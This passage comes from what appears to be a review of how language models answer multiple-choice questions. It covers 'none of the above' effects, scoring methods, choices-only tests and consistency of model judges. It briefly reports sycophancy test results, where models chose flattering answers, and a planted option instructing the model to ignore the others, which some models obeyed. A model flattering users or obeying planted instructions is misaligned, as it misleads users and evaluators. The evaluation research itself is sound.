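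However, when the phrase replaced a distractor, the average accuracy of the 28 models fell from 73.8% to 67.4%, which suggests that they sometimes chose the phrase when it was wrong. Aversion to the phrase is therefore not the whole explanation, because a model that never chose it would have done better with fewer wrong options to choose from.

Training can change how readily a model chooses "none of the above". The same researchers trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of right and wrong responses to questions with and without the phrase, and compared it with a version trained only on ordinary questions. When "none of the above" was correct, accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 28.5% for the other version. When it was a distractor, accuracy was lower, at 54.7% compared with 64.1%. Accuracy on ordinary questions was nearly the same. The training seems to have changed how the model chooses an answer much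 more than what it knows, and part of the gain came from choosing "none of the above" more often, whether or not it was right.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues favour memorisation as an explanation. If a model has seen a question and its answer in training, removing that answer takes away what it remembers. They expected larger losses on public questions than on private ones, and in the original language than in translation. The average loss was indeed larger on the public MMLU questions (57%) than on the private exam (50%). But the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty, and a loss of half the accuracy on private questions is too large to attribute to memorised answers.

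In both sets, the loss was slightly larger in translation than in the original language. On MMLU, it was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish translation. On the private exam, it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English translation. The paper counts the effect of translation as a sign of memorisation, but memorisation would predict a larger loss in the original language. The differences are small enough to be noise, so they are little evidence for or against memorisation.

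### Do models avoid rejecting the question?

A multiple-choice question implies that one of its options is right, and a model trained to follow instructions may pick one even when it can work out that they are all wrong. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions that had two wrong options and no "none of the above". One question was 0 + 0, with the options 1 and 4 and an instruction to reply only with A or B. A model got credit for saying that neither option was right or for giving the correct answer.

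GPT-4o answered every simple addition correctly when one option was right. When both options were wrong, it never objected unless the prompt mentioned that the answer might be missing, and even then it objected in only 0.9% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected in 0.1% of cases without that warning and in 99% with it. Difficulty with the sums therefore can't explain why either model failed to object.

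The test tells models to reply only with A or B but gives credit only for responses that this instruction forbids, so a low score reflects instruction-following at least as much as poor judgement. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the wrong numbers with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku still chose options. Even a very lenient threshold should not accept "chair" as the answer to a sum, so these choices are better explained by a tendency not to reject the question. Models objected more often without the restrictive instruction, and also when asked to write out their reasoning.

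Further training had mixed effects. Without a warning, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B objected in 99% of cases, and the version trained on human preferences objected in 16%. In the DeepSeekMath-7B family, the rate fell from 92% to 12% after training on instructions, then rose to 100% in the version also trained on human preferences. Góral and colleagues found that people show a similar tendency to follow flawed instructions, and suggest that human raters may pass it on to models through the preferences they record.

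### Results from 2026

Newer models are far more likely to reject a set of options with no correct answer, but they don't do so reliably. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions and let models reply "ABSTAIN". They counted a model's failures only on questions it had answered correctly in all three runs of the original test, which largely rules out missing knowledge as the cause.

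GPT-5 still chose a wrong option in 10.2% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4% and Gemini 3.0 Flash in 9.1%, even with written reasoning and an explicit instruction to abstain if no option was correct. The researchers ran these models at low or medium reasoning effort, so the models may fail less often at full effort. On a smaller set of 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option in 42.2% of cases, compared with 12.8% on the mathematics set. The two sets differ in more than subject, but the gap resembles the one between mathematics and business ethics in older models.

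Flawed questions can inflate such failure rates. One original question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots and gave "1:04" as the correct answer, but "15:60" was also an option. Kim and Jung removed 119 questions with doubtful labels or a second defensible answer. Without this step, GPT-5's failure rate would have been 13.5% instead of 10.2%.

The prompt also stated a scoring rule, with 4 points for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty *c* for a wrong answer. A model that gives an option a probability *p* of being correct should choose it if

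$$4p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if } p > \frac{c}{4+c}$$

With a penalty of 1 point, guessing raises the expected score whenever *p* is above 20%. The threshold is 11% for a penalty of 0.5 points and 33% for a penalty of 2 points. If models' answers depended on these odds, a higher penalty should have led to fewer wrong choices, but GPT-5-mini's failure rate stayed at about 13% under all three penalties.

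The instructions had a much larger effect. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option in 31.2% of cases when the prompt only explained the scoring, and in 32.5% when it included an instruction to abstain if unsure. The rate fell to 9.1% when the instruction was to abstain if none of the choices was correct. Much of this model's failure seems to come from answering as if one of the options must be correct.

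*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed et al., 2026) compared ways of allowing a "none" answer on the same reading questions, with extended reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. One version listed "none of these" among the options, and another only said in the instructions that the model could answer "none". When the correct answer was missing, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong option in 10% of cases in the first version and 12% in the second. For the older and much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 46% and 98%. Many of Qwen3-8B's failures in the second version therefore came from how the test offered the "none" answer.

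Another version put the options for five questions about the same passage into one list, and again allowed "none" only in the instructions. When no option was correct, Gemini 3.6 Flash still chose one in 28% of cases in this version, compared with 12% when "none of these" was listed. But listing the phrase also increased how often it answered "none" when the correct option was present, from 14% to 27%. A test needs items both with and without a correct option, because an evaluator who measures only how often a model rejects bad options could mistake a general tendency to answer "none" for better judgement.

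### "All of the above"

Ram and Qian (2024), in *A Study on the Vulnerability of Test Questions against ChatGPT-based Cheating*, gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) more than 11,000 medical entrance exam questions from the MedMCQA dataset. It answered 59.5% of ordinary questions correctly. Where "all of the above" was the right answer, ChatGPT scored 98%. Where it was a wrong option, ChatGPT still chose it 81% of the time, so it scored 16%.

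The high score is therefore little evidence that ChatGPT judged the individual options. A program that always chose the phrase would score 100% when it was right and 0% when it was wrong. Results were similar on a smaller set of physics questions, where accuracy was 100% when the phrase was right and 27% when it was wrong. Other format changes affected accuracy far less. It was 4 to 5% lower on questions with several correct options, and about 6% lower on "all of the following are true except" questions.

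A lenient threshold would make a model choose "all of the above" too often, since accepting two options is enough to settle on it. The true-or-false results from Wang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the size of this effect. On the MedMCQA items that it answered consistently, ChatGPT-3.5 accepted 77% of correct options and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose an item has one correct option, two wrong ones and "all of the above". If each judgement is independent, the chance of accepting at least two of the three options is

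$$0.766\,(1 - 0.699^2) + 0.234 \times 0.301^2 \approx 0.41$$

This is about half of the 81% that Ram and Qian observed. Their questions were probably harder than the ones ChatGPT answered consistently, and exam writers may choose especially plausible distractors to go with "all of the above". Even so, the gap suggests that the phrase itself made the model more likely to choose that option.

Ram and Qian's breakdown covers items with the phrase at option D, so a preference for the last position could also have contributed. That preference cannot fully explain the result, because ChatGPT chose "none of the above" in the same position only 37% of the time when it was wrong. Moving the phrase to other positions would measure the effect of position directly. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* includes a test with "all of the above" as a fifth option that is always wrong. The ranking of the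 models hardly changed, but every model could still have lost accuracy.

Ram and Qian also found that ChatGPT chose "none of the above" 77% of the time when that was the correct answer, which seems to contradict the later studies. Wang and colleagues measured only 36% for ChatGPT-3.5 on MedMCQA items where the phrase had replaced the correct option. One possible reason is that Ram and Qian used questions written with "none of the above" as the intended answer. The question writers didn't need distractors close to a listed correct option, and the model may have seen some of the questions in training. Results from items where "none of the above" replaced the correct option may therefore not carry over to ordinary exams.

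### "Select all that apply"

Items with several correct options need a scoring rule for partly correct answers. Suppose the correct options are A, C and E, and a model selects A and C. Its precision, the share of selected options that are correct, is 100%. Its recall, the share of correct options that it selected, is 67%. The Jaccard index divides the number of correctly selected options by the number that are correct, selected or both, which also gives 67%. Under exact match, the model scores zero because it missed E.

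Exact match is harsh because one mistake cancels every correct judgement on the item. If a model judges each of five statements correctly 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all five right in only

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

or 33% of items. To reach 80% exact match, it would have to judge each statement correctly almost 96% of the time. The result also depends on how the mistakes are spread. If they all fall on the same items, a model with 80% accuracy per statement gets 80% exact match. If every item contains exactly one mistake, it gets none. Two models can thus have the same accuracy on individual statements and very different scores. On the other hand, blind guessing on five statements succeeds only about 3% of the time, against 25% on an ordinary four-option item.

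Xu and colleagues' SATA-Bench has 1,604 questions on topics such as law, biomedicine and news, each with at least two correct options. They tested 27 models available by spring 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's o3 had the highest exact match, at 41.8%, with a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 81.2%. People without expertise in the subjects got 17.9% exact match. The questions have about nine options on average, so by the same arithmetic, a model that judged about 91% of the options correctly would match o3's score.

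The typical error was to select too few options. Llama 3.1 70B had a precision of 90% but a recall of only 61%, and on average it selected 1.1 fewer options than it should have. Xu and colleagues suspect that models have learned this from tests with a single correct answer. A threshold that is too strict would have the same effect. But the failures with "none of the above" would be explained by a threshold that is too lenient, so models do not seem to apply the same threshold in every format.

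Telling the three models in that experiment how many options were correct helped a great deal, but they still got almost half of the questions wrong, so they must also have misjudged or misranked individual options. Giving them only the average number of correct options for the whole test lowered exact match from 33% to 27%. Asking them to examine the options one by one did not help either (30.5%).

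Xu and colleagues also split each question into several ordinary items, each containing one of the correct options and all the distractors. The models answered every item correctly for 45.5% of the questions. They could often distinguish each correct option from the distractors, but had trouble selecting the right number of options when several correct ones appeared together.

For smaller models, the researchers compared ways of turning judgements about the options into a selection. Selecting options with a threshold on letter probabilities gave Phi-3 7B an exact match of 3%. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option raised this to 25%, and raised Qwen2.5-14B's exact match from 6% to 26%. The letter probabilities had left out much of the information these models had about the options. But separate questions bring back the problem of a lenient threshold. An 8-billion-parameter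 distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 accepted so many options that its recall was 90%, its precision 40% and its exact match 0.1%.

Their own method, Choice Funnel, shows all the options together, takes the most probable one, removes it and asks again. After the first round, it adds "none of the above" to the list as a signal to stop. It can also stop when a probability passes a set limit, and it corrects for the model's preference for certain letters. It reached 29% exact match with Phi-3 7B and 28% with Qwen2.5-14B, slightly more than asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option. The models may have benefited from seeing the options side by side, but the method also changes the decision rule, so the gain is not clear evidence that the models compare options.

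## How much does seeing the options together help?

A model can compare options only if it sees them together, so one test for comparison is to switch from cloze scoring to joint presentation and measure how much accuracy rises. The gain is often 20 points or more, but the switch also changes several other things, most of which could raise accuracy without any comparison.

### From cloze scoring to joint presentation

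In December 2024, Borchmann tested base models with both methods on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions. Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% with cloze scoring and 93% with joint presentation. Scores on the easier part rose much less, and the gap between the two parts shrank by up to a factor of six. Much of ARC-Challenge's apparent difficulty therefore came from the testing method. On OpenBookQA, another science test, the same model rose from 48% to 89%. On SIQA, a test of social common sense, the best models came within about 5 points of people with joint presentation. Researchers had taken an earlier, wider gap on SIQA as a sign that models lack social intelligence.

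Some developers had switched scoring methods between model generations without announcing it. Borchmann found this by rerunning the tests both ways and checking which result matched the published one. Meta reported 57.4% on ARC-Challenge for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, an apparent gain of 35 points. When both models were scored the same way, the gain was 7 points under cloze scoring (from 57.4% to 64.2%) or 12 points under joint presentation (from 79.6% to 91.3%).

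Borchmann attributes part of the rise to the 31% of ARC-Challenge questions that GPT-4o had classified as requiring the other options. Even if Llama 3.1 70B had guessed on all of these under cloze scoring, with a 25% chance of success, and answered every one correctly under joint presentation, its overall score would have risen by only about 23 points (0.31 × 0.75). The actual rise was 29 points, so its accuracy on separable questions must have risen too.

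A likely reason is that cloze scoring handles them badly. Borchmann's OpenBookQA results include a version of cloze scoring that corrects for how probable each option's text is without the question. This correction raised the original Llama 65B's accuracy from 47% to 60%, about as much as showing it the options together did (59%). For Llama 3 70B, the correction raised accuracy from 49% to 59%, while showing the options together raised it to 88%. Avoiding the faults of cloze scoring could explain all of the older model's gain from seeing the options, but the newer model's gain needs a further explanation.

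Seeing the options together does not help every model. On questions about irony, metaphor and similar uses of language, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did better with cloze scoring than with lettered options.

### Preferences that ignore the question

Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, measured how often a model's preference comes from the options themselves rather than from the question. They rescored the two highest-scoring options with the question deleted. If more than half of the winner's lead remained, they called the decision choice-sensitive. In models of up to 72 billion parameters that answered without written reasoning, about 50 to 60% of decisions were choice-sensitive under cloze scoring, compared with 20 to 40% under joint presentation. The rate was similarly low when the model saw all the options but the researchers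 scored each option's text instead of its letter. The improvement therefore seems to come from showing the options together, not from scoring letters.

They also replaced one distractor with an option that no person would choose. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, this option was "Hello, everyone." Under cloze scoring without a length correction, Llama 3.1 8B chose the greeting in 93% of items, because it is a common phrase. With a length correction, a longer greeting scored highest in 41% of ARC-Challenge items.

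Cho and colleagues propose a score that isolates the question's influence, the Normalized Probability Shift by the Question:

$$\text{NPSQ}(x) = \frac{\log P(x \mid Q, C) - \log P(x \mid C)}{-\log P(x \mid C)}$$

Here *x* is an option, *Q* is the question, and *C* is any text in the prompt that shows the options, which is empty under cloze scoring. The numerator is the rise in the option's log-probability when the question is added, and the denominator is the largest possible rise. Suppose "solar" has a log-probability of −10 without the renewable-energy question and −7 with it, while a greeting stays at −6. Ordinary cloze scoring picks the greeting because −6 is higher than −7. NPSQ picks "solar" because it scores 3/10 = 0.3 and the greeting scores 0. With NPSQ, Llama 3.1 8B chose the greetings in fewer than 0.2% of items.

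NPSQ raised accuracy under cloze scoring and slightly lowered it under joint presentation. A model's preference for some options regardless of the question usually leads to wrong answers when the model scores each option alone, but more often helps than hurts when it sees them all. Some of the benefit of joint presentation therefore comes from information in the list of options, and NPSQ removes that benefit whether the model got it from a shortcut or from knowledge of the subject.

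NPSQ doesn't score options independently when they appear together, either, because changing one option can change the NPSQ of the others. With NPSQ, Llama 3.1 8B still chose a planted option 10% of the time on MMLU when that option told it to ignore the others, down from 27% with ordinary scoring.

### Taking the options away

Cloze scoring still supplies the text of the right answer. In a stricter comparison, the model gets only the question and must write the answer itself. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) made this comparison with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. In one condition, the model saw the question and options before it reasoned in writing. In another, it reasoned and answered without any options. In a two-stage condition, it reasoned about the question before seeing the options.

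Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. The difference was even larger for reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning before every answer.

Guessing accounts for part of such a gain. A model that knows the answer to a share $A_{\text{free}}$ of the questions, and guesses blindly among *k* options on the rest, scores $A_{\text{free}} + (1 - A_{\text{free}})/k$. Raman and colleagues subtract this from the accuracy with options and call the remainder exploitation:

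$$E = A_{\text{options}} - \left(A_{\text{free}} + \frac{1 - A_{\text{free}}}{k}\right)$$

If a model scores 60% without options and 90% with four, guessing on the 40% it missed would raise its score to 70%, so *E* is 20 points. Nearly every model did better with options than guessing would explain. The three reasoning models with the highest *E* all had fewer than 14 billion parameters. Larger ones had less room to gain, since nearly all reasoning models scored above 90% with options and OpenAI's o3 already scored 77% without them.

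"Exploitation" is a loaded name for this quantity, because it would also be positive for a model that compared the options sensibly. Strict marking may have inflated it too, because the program that graded the written answers marked a number wrong if the model gave extra digits that did not match.

Raman and colleagues removed questions with wording such as "which of the following" or "which is the most", because these make little sense without options. This filter must have left few relational questions. The large gains therefore came mostly from questions where a model could judge each option alone.

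*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found a much smaller difference. Five models answered 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, 50 of them from MMLU. On the MMLU items, accuracy was 85.4% with options and 76.2% without, and each model scored 7 to 11 points higher with options. Three of the 50 questions were unsuitable for the comparison because they referred to options that the open-ended version no longer showed. When the models answered directly, leaving out these three questions reduced the gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points, so they accounted for about a third of it.

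Harder questions seem to produce larger gaps. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that the average accuracy of 11 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 66% to 51% without options. The best model fell from 91% to 77%. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions and report that accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two models with specialist medical training lost the most. However, this study did not filter out questions that depend on their options. All three studies used language models to mark the written answers, so the gaps partly reflect a change in how answers were marked.

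### Where does the gain come from?

A model that calculates 41.8 and finds 42 among the options can pick the nearest one. Raman and colleagues looked at questions that models got right with options but wrong without them, and checked how often picking the nearest option could explain the difference. For reasoning models, it could explain only about 23% of cases. The share was higher for some other models, at 54% for Mistral 7B and 86% for Gemma 3 12B.

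A model can also work backwards from the options. If a question asks for the solution of 3*x* + 5 = 26 and the options are 5, 7, 9 and 11, the model can try each number in the equation instead of solving it. Similarly, it can eliminate options that contain a factual error. Both methods use the options but don't require comparing them, because the model can check 7 without knowing that 9 is on the list. The same is true of picking the number nearest to 41.8.

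In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) investigated at what stage the options help AI agents that search through a video for evidence before answering a question about it. An agent first completed its search without seeing the options. The researchers then restored its saved history and showed it the options only for the final choice. They also had a separate language model match the agent's written answer to the closest option. The table gives the results for one agent, Gaia, on three video tests. The last column has two figures because two language models marked the written answers.

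| Test | Options from the start | Options only for the final choice | Written answer matched to an option | Written answer marked as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 85.5% | 85.5% | 78.4% | 55.5% / 55.2% |
| EgoSchema | 81.0% | 80.8% | 72.8% | 18.2% / 24.2% |
| LVBench | 82.3% | 79.2% | 67.8% | 58.7% / 53.3% |

On EgoSchema, using a model to match the agent's written answers to the options raised accuracy by about 50 points, even though the agent had not seen the options. Many of its answers were apparently close to the right option but lacked the form or detail that grading required. The matching model can also pick the right option by chance or rule out options that clearly don't fit. Letting the agent choose for itself added another 7 to 11 points on the three tests, while letting it see the options during the search added at most 3.

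Options shown late were less useful in the experiments by Raman and colleagues. In their two-stage condition, models without built-in reasoning and the Qwen3 models, whose reasoning the researchers could switch off, had to pick a letter as soon as they saw the options. After a correction for what the options alone reveal about the answer, all but one of these models did worse than when they had seen the options from the start. Many of the questions had a number or formula as the answer, and trying out each option during the reasoning is particularly useful for such questions.

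Producing an answer may simply be harder than recognizing one. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) supports this with pruned models, from which researchers have removed part of the network to save computation. Of the accuracy they could lose, these models lost 21% when they had to write an answer unaided, 10% when they wrote it with the candidate answers in view, and 5% when evaluators only scored the candidates.

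To isolate the benefit of seeing rival options, an evaluator should show the model the text of each option whether the options are presented together or separately. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* comes close to this. It tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option, on tasks such as identifying what a bank customer wants. One condition presented the options together. The other asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option and chose the one with the highest probability of "yes". Accuracy was 8.7 points lower with separate questions. With 128 options, it was 69% with separate questions and 85% when the options were presented together.

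This is better evidence for comparison than a gain over cloze scoring, because neither condition relies on how common an option's wording is. But Jev may be worse at yes-or-no questions than at choosing from a list. The study also tested Kev-4B, a model that always scores options independently. On difficult items with two options, Kev-4B was right 74.7% of the time and Jev 72.9%. With 255 options, most from unrelated subjects, Kev-4B fell to 57.8% and Jev to 62.7%. Seeing the options together may therefore help more when the list is long.

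### When options make answers worse

Showing the options can raise average accuracy and still do harm on many items. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) tested models on questions about long recordings, with and without options. In 19% of cases, a model succeeded only with options, and in 6% it succeeded only without them. In the rest, the model succeeded in both formats, failed in both, or gave a partly correct written answer. On one item, all five models answered correctly without options, but four chose a more dramatic distractor when they saw the options.

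Reasoning models can also try to justify an option instead of working out the answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes this on HiToM, which tests whether a model can infer what one character believes about another's beliefs. Removing the options substantially improved the reasoning models' scores.

Safety tests can show the same reversal. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Gringras found that models gave acceptable answers 33.7% of the time with options and 53.3% without them. The multiple-choice version may lower scores by showing the model the flattering answer, but the two versions were also marked differently.

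### Answering without the question

In a choices-only test, the model sees the options but not the question. If the options are coal, oil, solar and natural gas, then solar, the only renewable source, is a reasonable guess. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) ran this test on four open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was clearly higher than it would be from always choosing the most common answer letter. Llama 2 70B reached 58.5% on HellaSwag. People wrote the correct endings in that benchmark and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed the answers.

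The same study also asked the models to judge each option alone as true or false, again without the question. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw the options together. Balepur and colleagues conclude that the models used relations between the options. The scoring weakens this evidence because it counted only the true-or-false verdicts. A model that accepted two options, including the right one, got half a point even if it was far more confident in the right one. Scoring each option alone on a graded scale might have closed some of the gap. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better when they judged the options separately.

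Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that a model may need real knowledge to score well from the choices alone, although high choices-only scores are usually taken to mean that the test is flawed or the model is cheating. They tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5, which scored 55.7% on ARC without the questions, and examined the written reasoning of three. The models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, noticed what options had in common (for example, that three were non-renewable resources), or guessed the missing question and answered it. When a model inferred a question on ARC, its question matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

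A model has to know something about energy sources to guess that a list containing coal and solar belongs to a question about renewable energy. A model that picks the right option without seeing the question may therefore be using knowledge of the subject, but its success doesn't show that it could have named solar without seeing it listed. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, although these explanations passed several consistency checks.

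*BenchMarker* (2026) gives the objection some support. Items that models could answer from the options alone were much easier for them in the ordinary test, but items the researchers had flagged for shortcuts were not.

Memorisation is another possible explanation. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the strongest models could reconstruct about one in four medical questions from the options, and they treat this as a sign that the models had seen the questions in training. But they asked the models for a question that tests the same knowledge, which a model might infer without having seen the original. Accuracy also held up on the questions that the models could not reconstruct. Newly written questions would better distinguish memorisation from inference, because a model cannot have memorised them.

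Some choices-only successes do involve comparing the options, but in a way that is irrelevant to the question. One question asks what best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle instead. Evaluators can fix individual questions this way, but adding more and harder distractors doesn't reliably solve the problem. Raman and colleagues found that most models gained less from the options alone on the ten-option MMLU-Pro than on the original MMLU, but two Mistral models gained more.

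## Do rankings and pairwise choices fit a fixed score for each option?

Suppose a model values three essays at 7, 5 and 4 points, whatever other essays it sees. If it always picks the highest value, its choices have to fit together in three ways:

- Its pairwise choices are transitive. It prefers the first essay to the second and the second to the third, so it must also prefer the first to the third.
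- Adding an essay never reverses its preference between two others. A fourth essay worth 6 points would leave the order of the other three unchanged.
- Its ranking of the whole list agrees with its choice in every pair.

An evaluator can check these predictions without knowing which essay is best, and so can use close contests, where inconsistencies are most likely to show. Much of the evidence therefore comes from models that act as judges, for example by choosing the better of two chatbot responses. Such a judge has no obvious reason to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, unlike a model that answers questions about rock-paper-scissors.

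### The Luce rule

Models often return probabilities instead of a single choice. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule that turns fixed values into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}$$

Softmax is the same rule with $v_i = e^{s_i}$, so adding an option again leaves the ratio between the others unchanged. If A has a value of 6 and B has a value of 3, adding an option C with a value of 3 lowers A's probability from 67% to 50% and B's from 33% to 25%.

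A weaker prediction holds even if the values vary randomly between occasions, as they do in what are called random utility models. A can win against B and C only on occasions when it would also have beaten B alone, so adding C cannot make A more likely. Choice theorists call this property regularity, and *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) notes that it holds for all random utility models. A change in the ratio of A to B is therefore evidence against the Luce rule, while a rise in A's probability when C is added is evidence against a much wider range of fixed-value models.

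### Separate scores and pairwise choices

If fixed values determine a model's choices, scoring options one at a time should produce the same order as comparing them in pairs. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) offers an early test from web search. Models reordered the 100 passages that a simpler search method had found for each query. The 20-billion-parameter model FLAN-UL2 judged the relevance of each passage separately in one condition and chose the more relevant of two passages in another. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders and gave each passage half a point if the two answers conflicted. The pairwise method scored 72.4 out of 100 on a measure of ranking quality, and separate judgements scored 64.6.

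This gain is weak evidence that the model compares passages. The model judged each passage against 99 others, in both orders, so mistakes in individual judgements had many chances to cancel out. Qin and colleagues point out that separate judgements are useful for ranking only if the model's probabilities are comparable across passages, whereas a pairwise choice only has to get the order right. A sorting procedure that skipped most pairs by assuming transitivity scored 71.9, so the pairwise choices seem to have fitted a single order quite well.

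*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a similar gap with GPT-5. The model scored chatbot responses one at a time from 0 to 100, and was also asked to choose the better response in each of 7,000 pairs. It used only about 20 different scores, so 59.8% of the pairs were tied. When it compared the responses directly, it called only 3.9% of the pairs ties. Landesberg attributes much of this gap to coarse scoring. Among pairs with tied scores where the reference ratings favoured one response, the direct choice was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 evidently had information that its written scores left out. That information might consist of precise internal values for each response, or it might only emerge when the model sees both.

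In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often a judge's separate scores on a five-point scale conflicted with its pairwise choices. The rate ranged from 23% for Llama 3.1 70B to 37% for Llama 3.2 3B, including cases where the judge gave two responses the same score but still preferred one. When the researchers used a 100-point scale and averaged all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, Llama 3.1 70B's rate fell from 23.3% to 14.9%, so more than a third of its conflicts were due to rough scoring. Some of the rest may come from prompt wording, since "How good is this response?" and "Which response is better?" are different questions.

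An evaluator would test the prediction about full rankings directly by asking a model to order a whole list and then to choose within each pair. But list rankings can be unreliable. When Qin and colleagues asked FLAN-UL2 for a full ranking, it often named only a few passages or listed their numbers in numerical order. They also cite earlier work in which GPT models ranked the same passages differently depending on the input order. Position bias alone will make such a ranking conflict with some pairwise choices, so the evaluator would first have to average the rankings over many input orders.

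### Circular preferences

Position bias can produce circular preferences even if a model never compares the options. A judge that always picks the first response will choose A over B, B over C and C over A if the three prompts list them in those orders. The remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders. Adjusting for a general preference for the first option would not be enough, because the bias differs between models and tasks. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 tasks. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), GPT-5 was 31 percentage points less likely to choose a product if it came first in a list of three.

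Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two models judge sets of three responses to the same instruction, comparing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive for 4% of instructions when the responses came from models of clearly different quality, and 8% when they came from models of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive for 21 to 23% of instructions, regardless of how much the models differed in quality.

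Random errors could explain rates like these. Suppose a judge's values put A above B and B above C, but each pairwise choice has a probability *e* of going wrong, independently of the others. A circle arises if the choice between A and C is the only one to go wrong, or the only one to go right. The chance of this is

$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

A judge that chose by coin toss would produce circles in 25% of cases, only slightly more than GPT-3.5-Turbo did. That fits the finding that swapping the order changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. After the researchers averaged over both orders, little preference remained to decide the winner. Errors on only 4 to 9% of choices would be enough to produce GPT-4-Turbo's rates of circles.

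An evaluator can estimate how often such errors occur by asking the same question many times. Yagubyan gave two small OpenAI models 29 pairs of good responses, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. By the formula, that rate would produce circles in about 12% of cases. The order of the responses varied randomly between trials, so the 13.6% includes some position bias. On average, a majority vote needed 11 trials to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-trial verdict.

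Sampling noise is a less likely explanation for GPT-4-Turbo's circles, because Xu, Ruis and colleagues used the model's probabilities at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness. Some circles also remained on instructions where all three preferences stayed the same after the swap. These circles are the most likely to come from comparing the responses. The judge might, for instance, give more weight to accuracy in one pair and to style in another. Prompt wording can't create a circle if all three pairs use the same prompt, since fixed values would still put the responses in some order. But wording can change the verdict when two responses are close, and in Yagubyan's study an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. A circle that remains after the prompt is reworded would therefore be much stronger evidence of comparison.

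Newer judges seem to produce very few strict circles. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4-mini, on 200 school texts and 200 student essays. They counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed when the two texts were presented in the opposite order. The share of strict circles rounded to 0.0% for every model on both sets.

They did find many triples in which A tied with B and B tied with C, but the judge preferred A to C. For most of the models, this happened in 4 to 14% of cases. Fixed scores can easily produce this pattern. If essays A, B and C are worth 5.6, 5.3 and 5.0 points and the judge cannot detect differences below 0.5, it will find a difference only between A and C. The rate of intransitive triples correlated strongly (0.93) with how often a judge changed its verdict when the order was reversed, and those changes were concentrated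 in close pairs. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs that human ratings placed furthest apart, but for only 66% of the closest.

Ties also explain most of the high rates in *TrustJudge*. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 15% of sets of five responses had at least one violation, and with Llama 3.2 3B, 55% did. Each set contains ten triples, and a violation in any of them counts. Breaking ties with the judge's probabilities lowered these rates to 4% and 18%.

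Written reasoning may make judges less consistent. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that it reduced position bias but increased intransitivity. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found that it made pairwise judgements more intransitive, even though accuracy was higher. A judge that reasons about each pair may use different criteria each time, which would be a form of comparison. Reasoning text also varies from run to run, so ruling out noise would require repeated trials.

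### Adding a third option

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested transitivity and the effect of adding an option. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk, and to reply with a single letter. When a model chose A over B and B over C, it also chose A over C in 86 to 100% of cases, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

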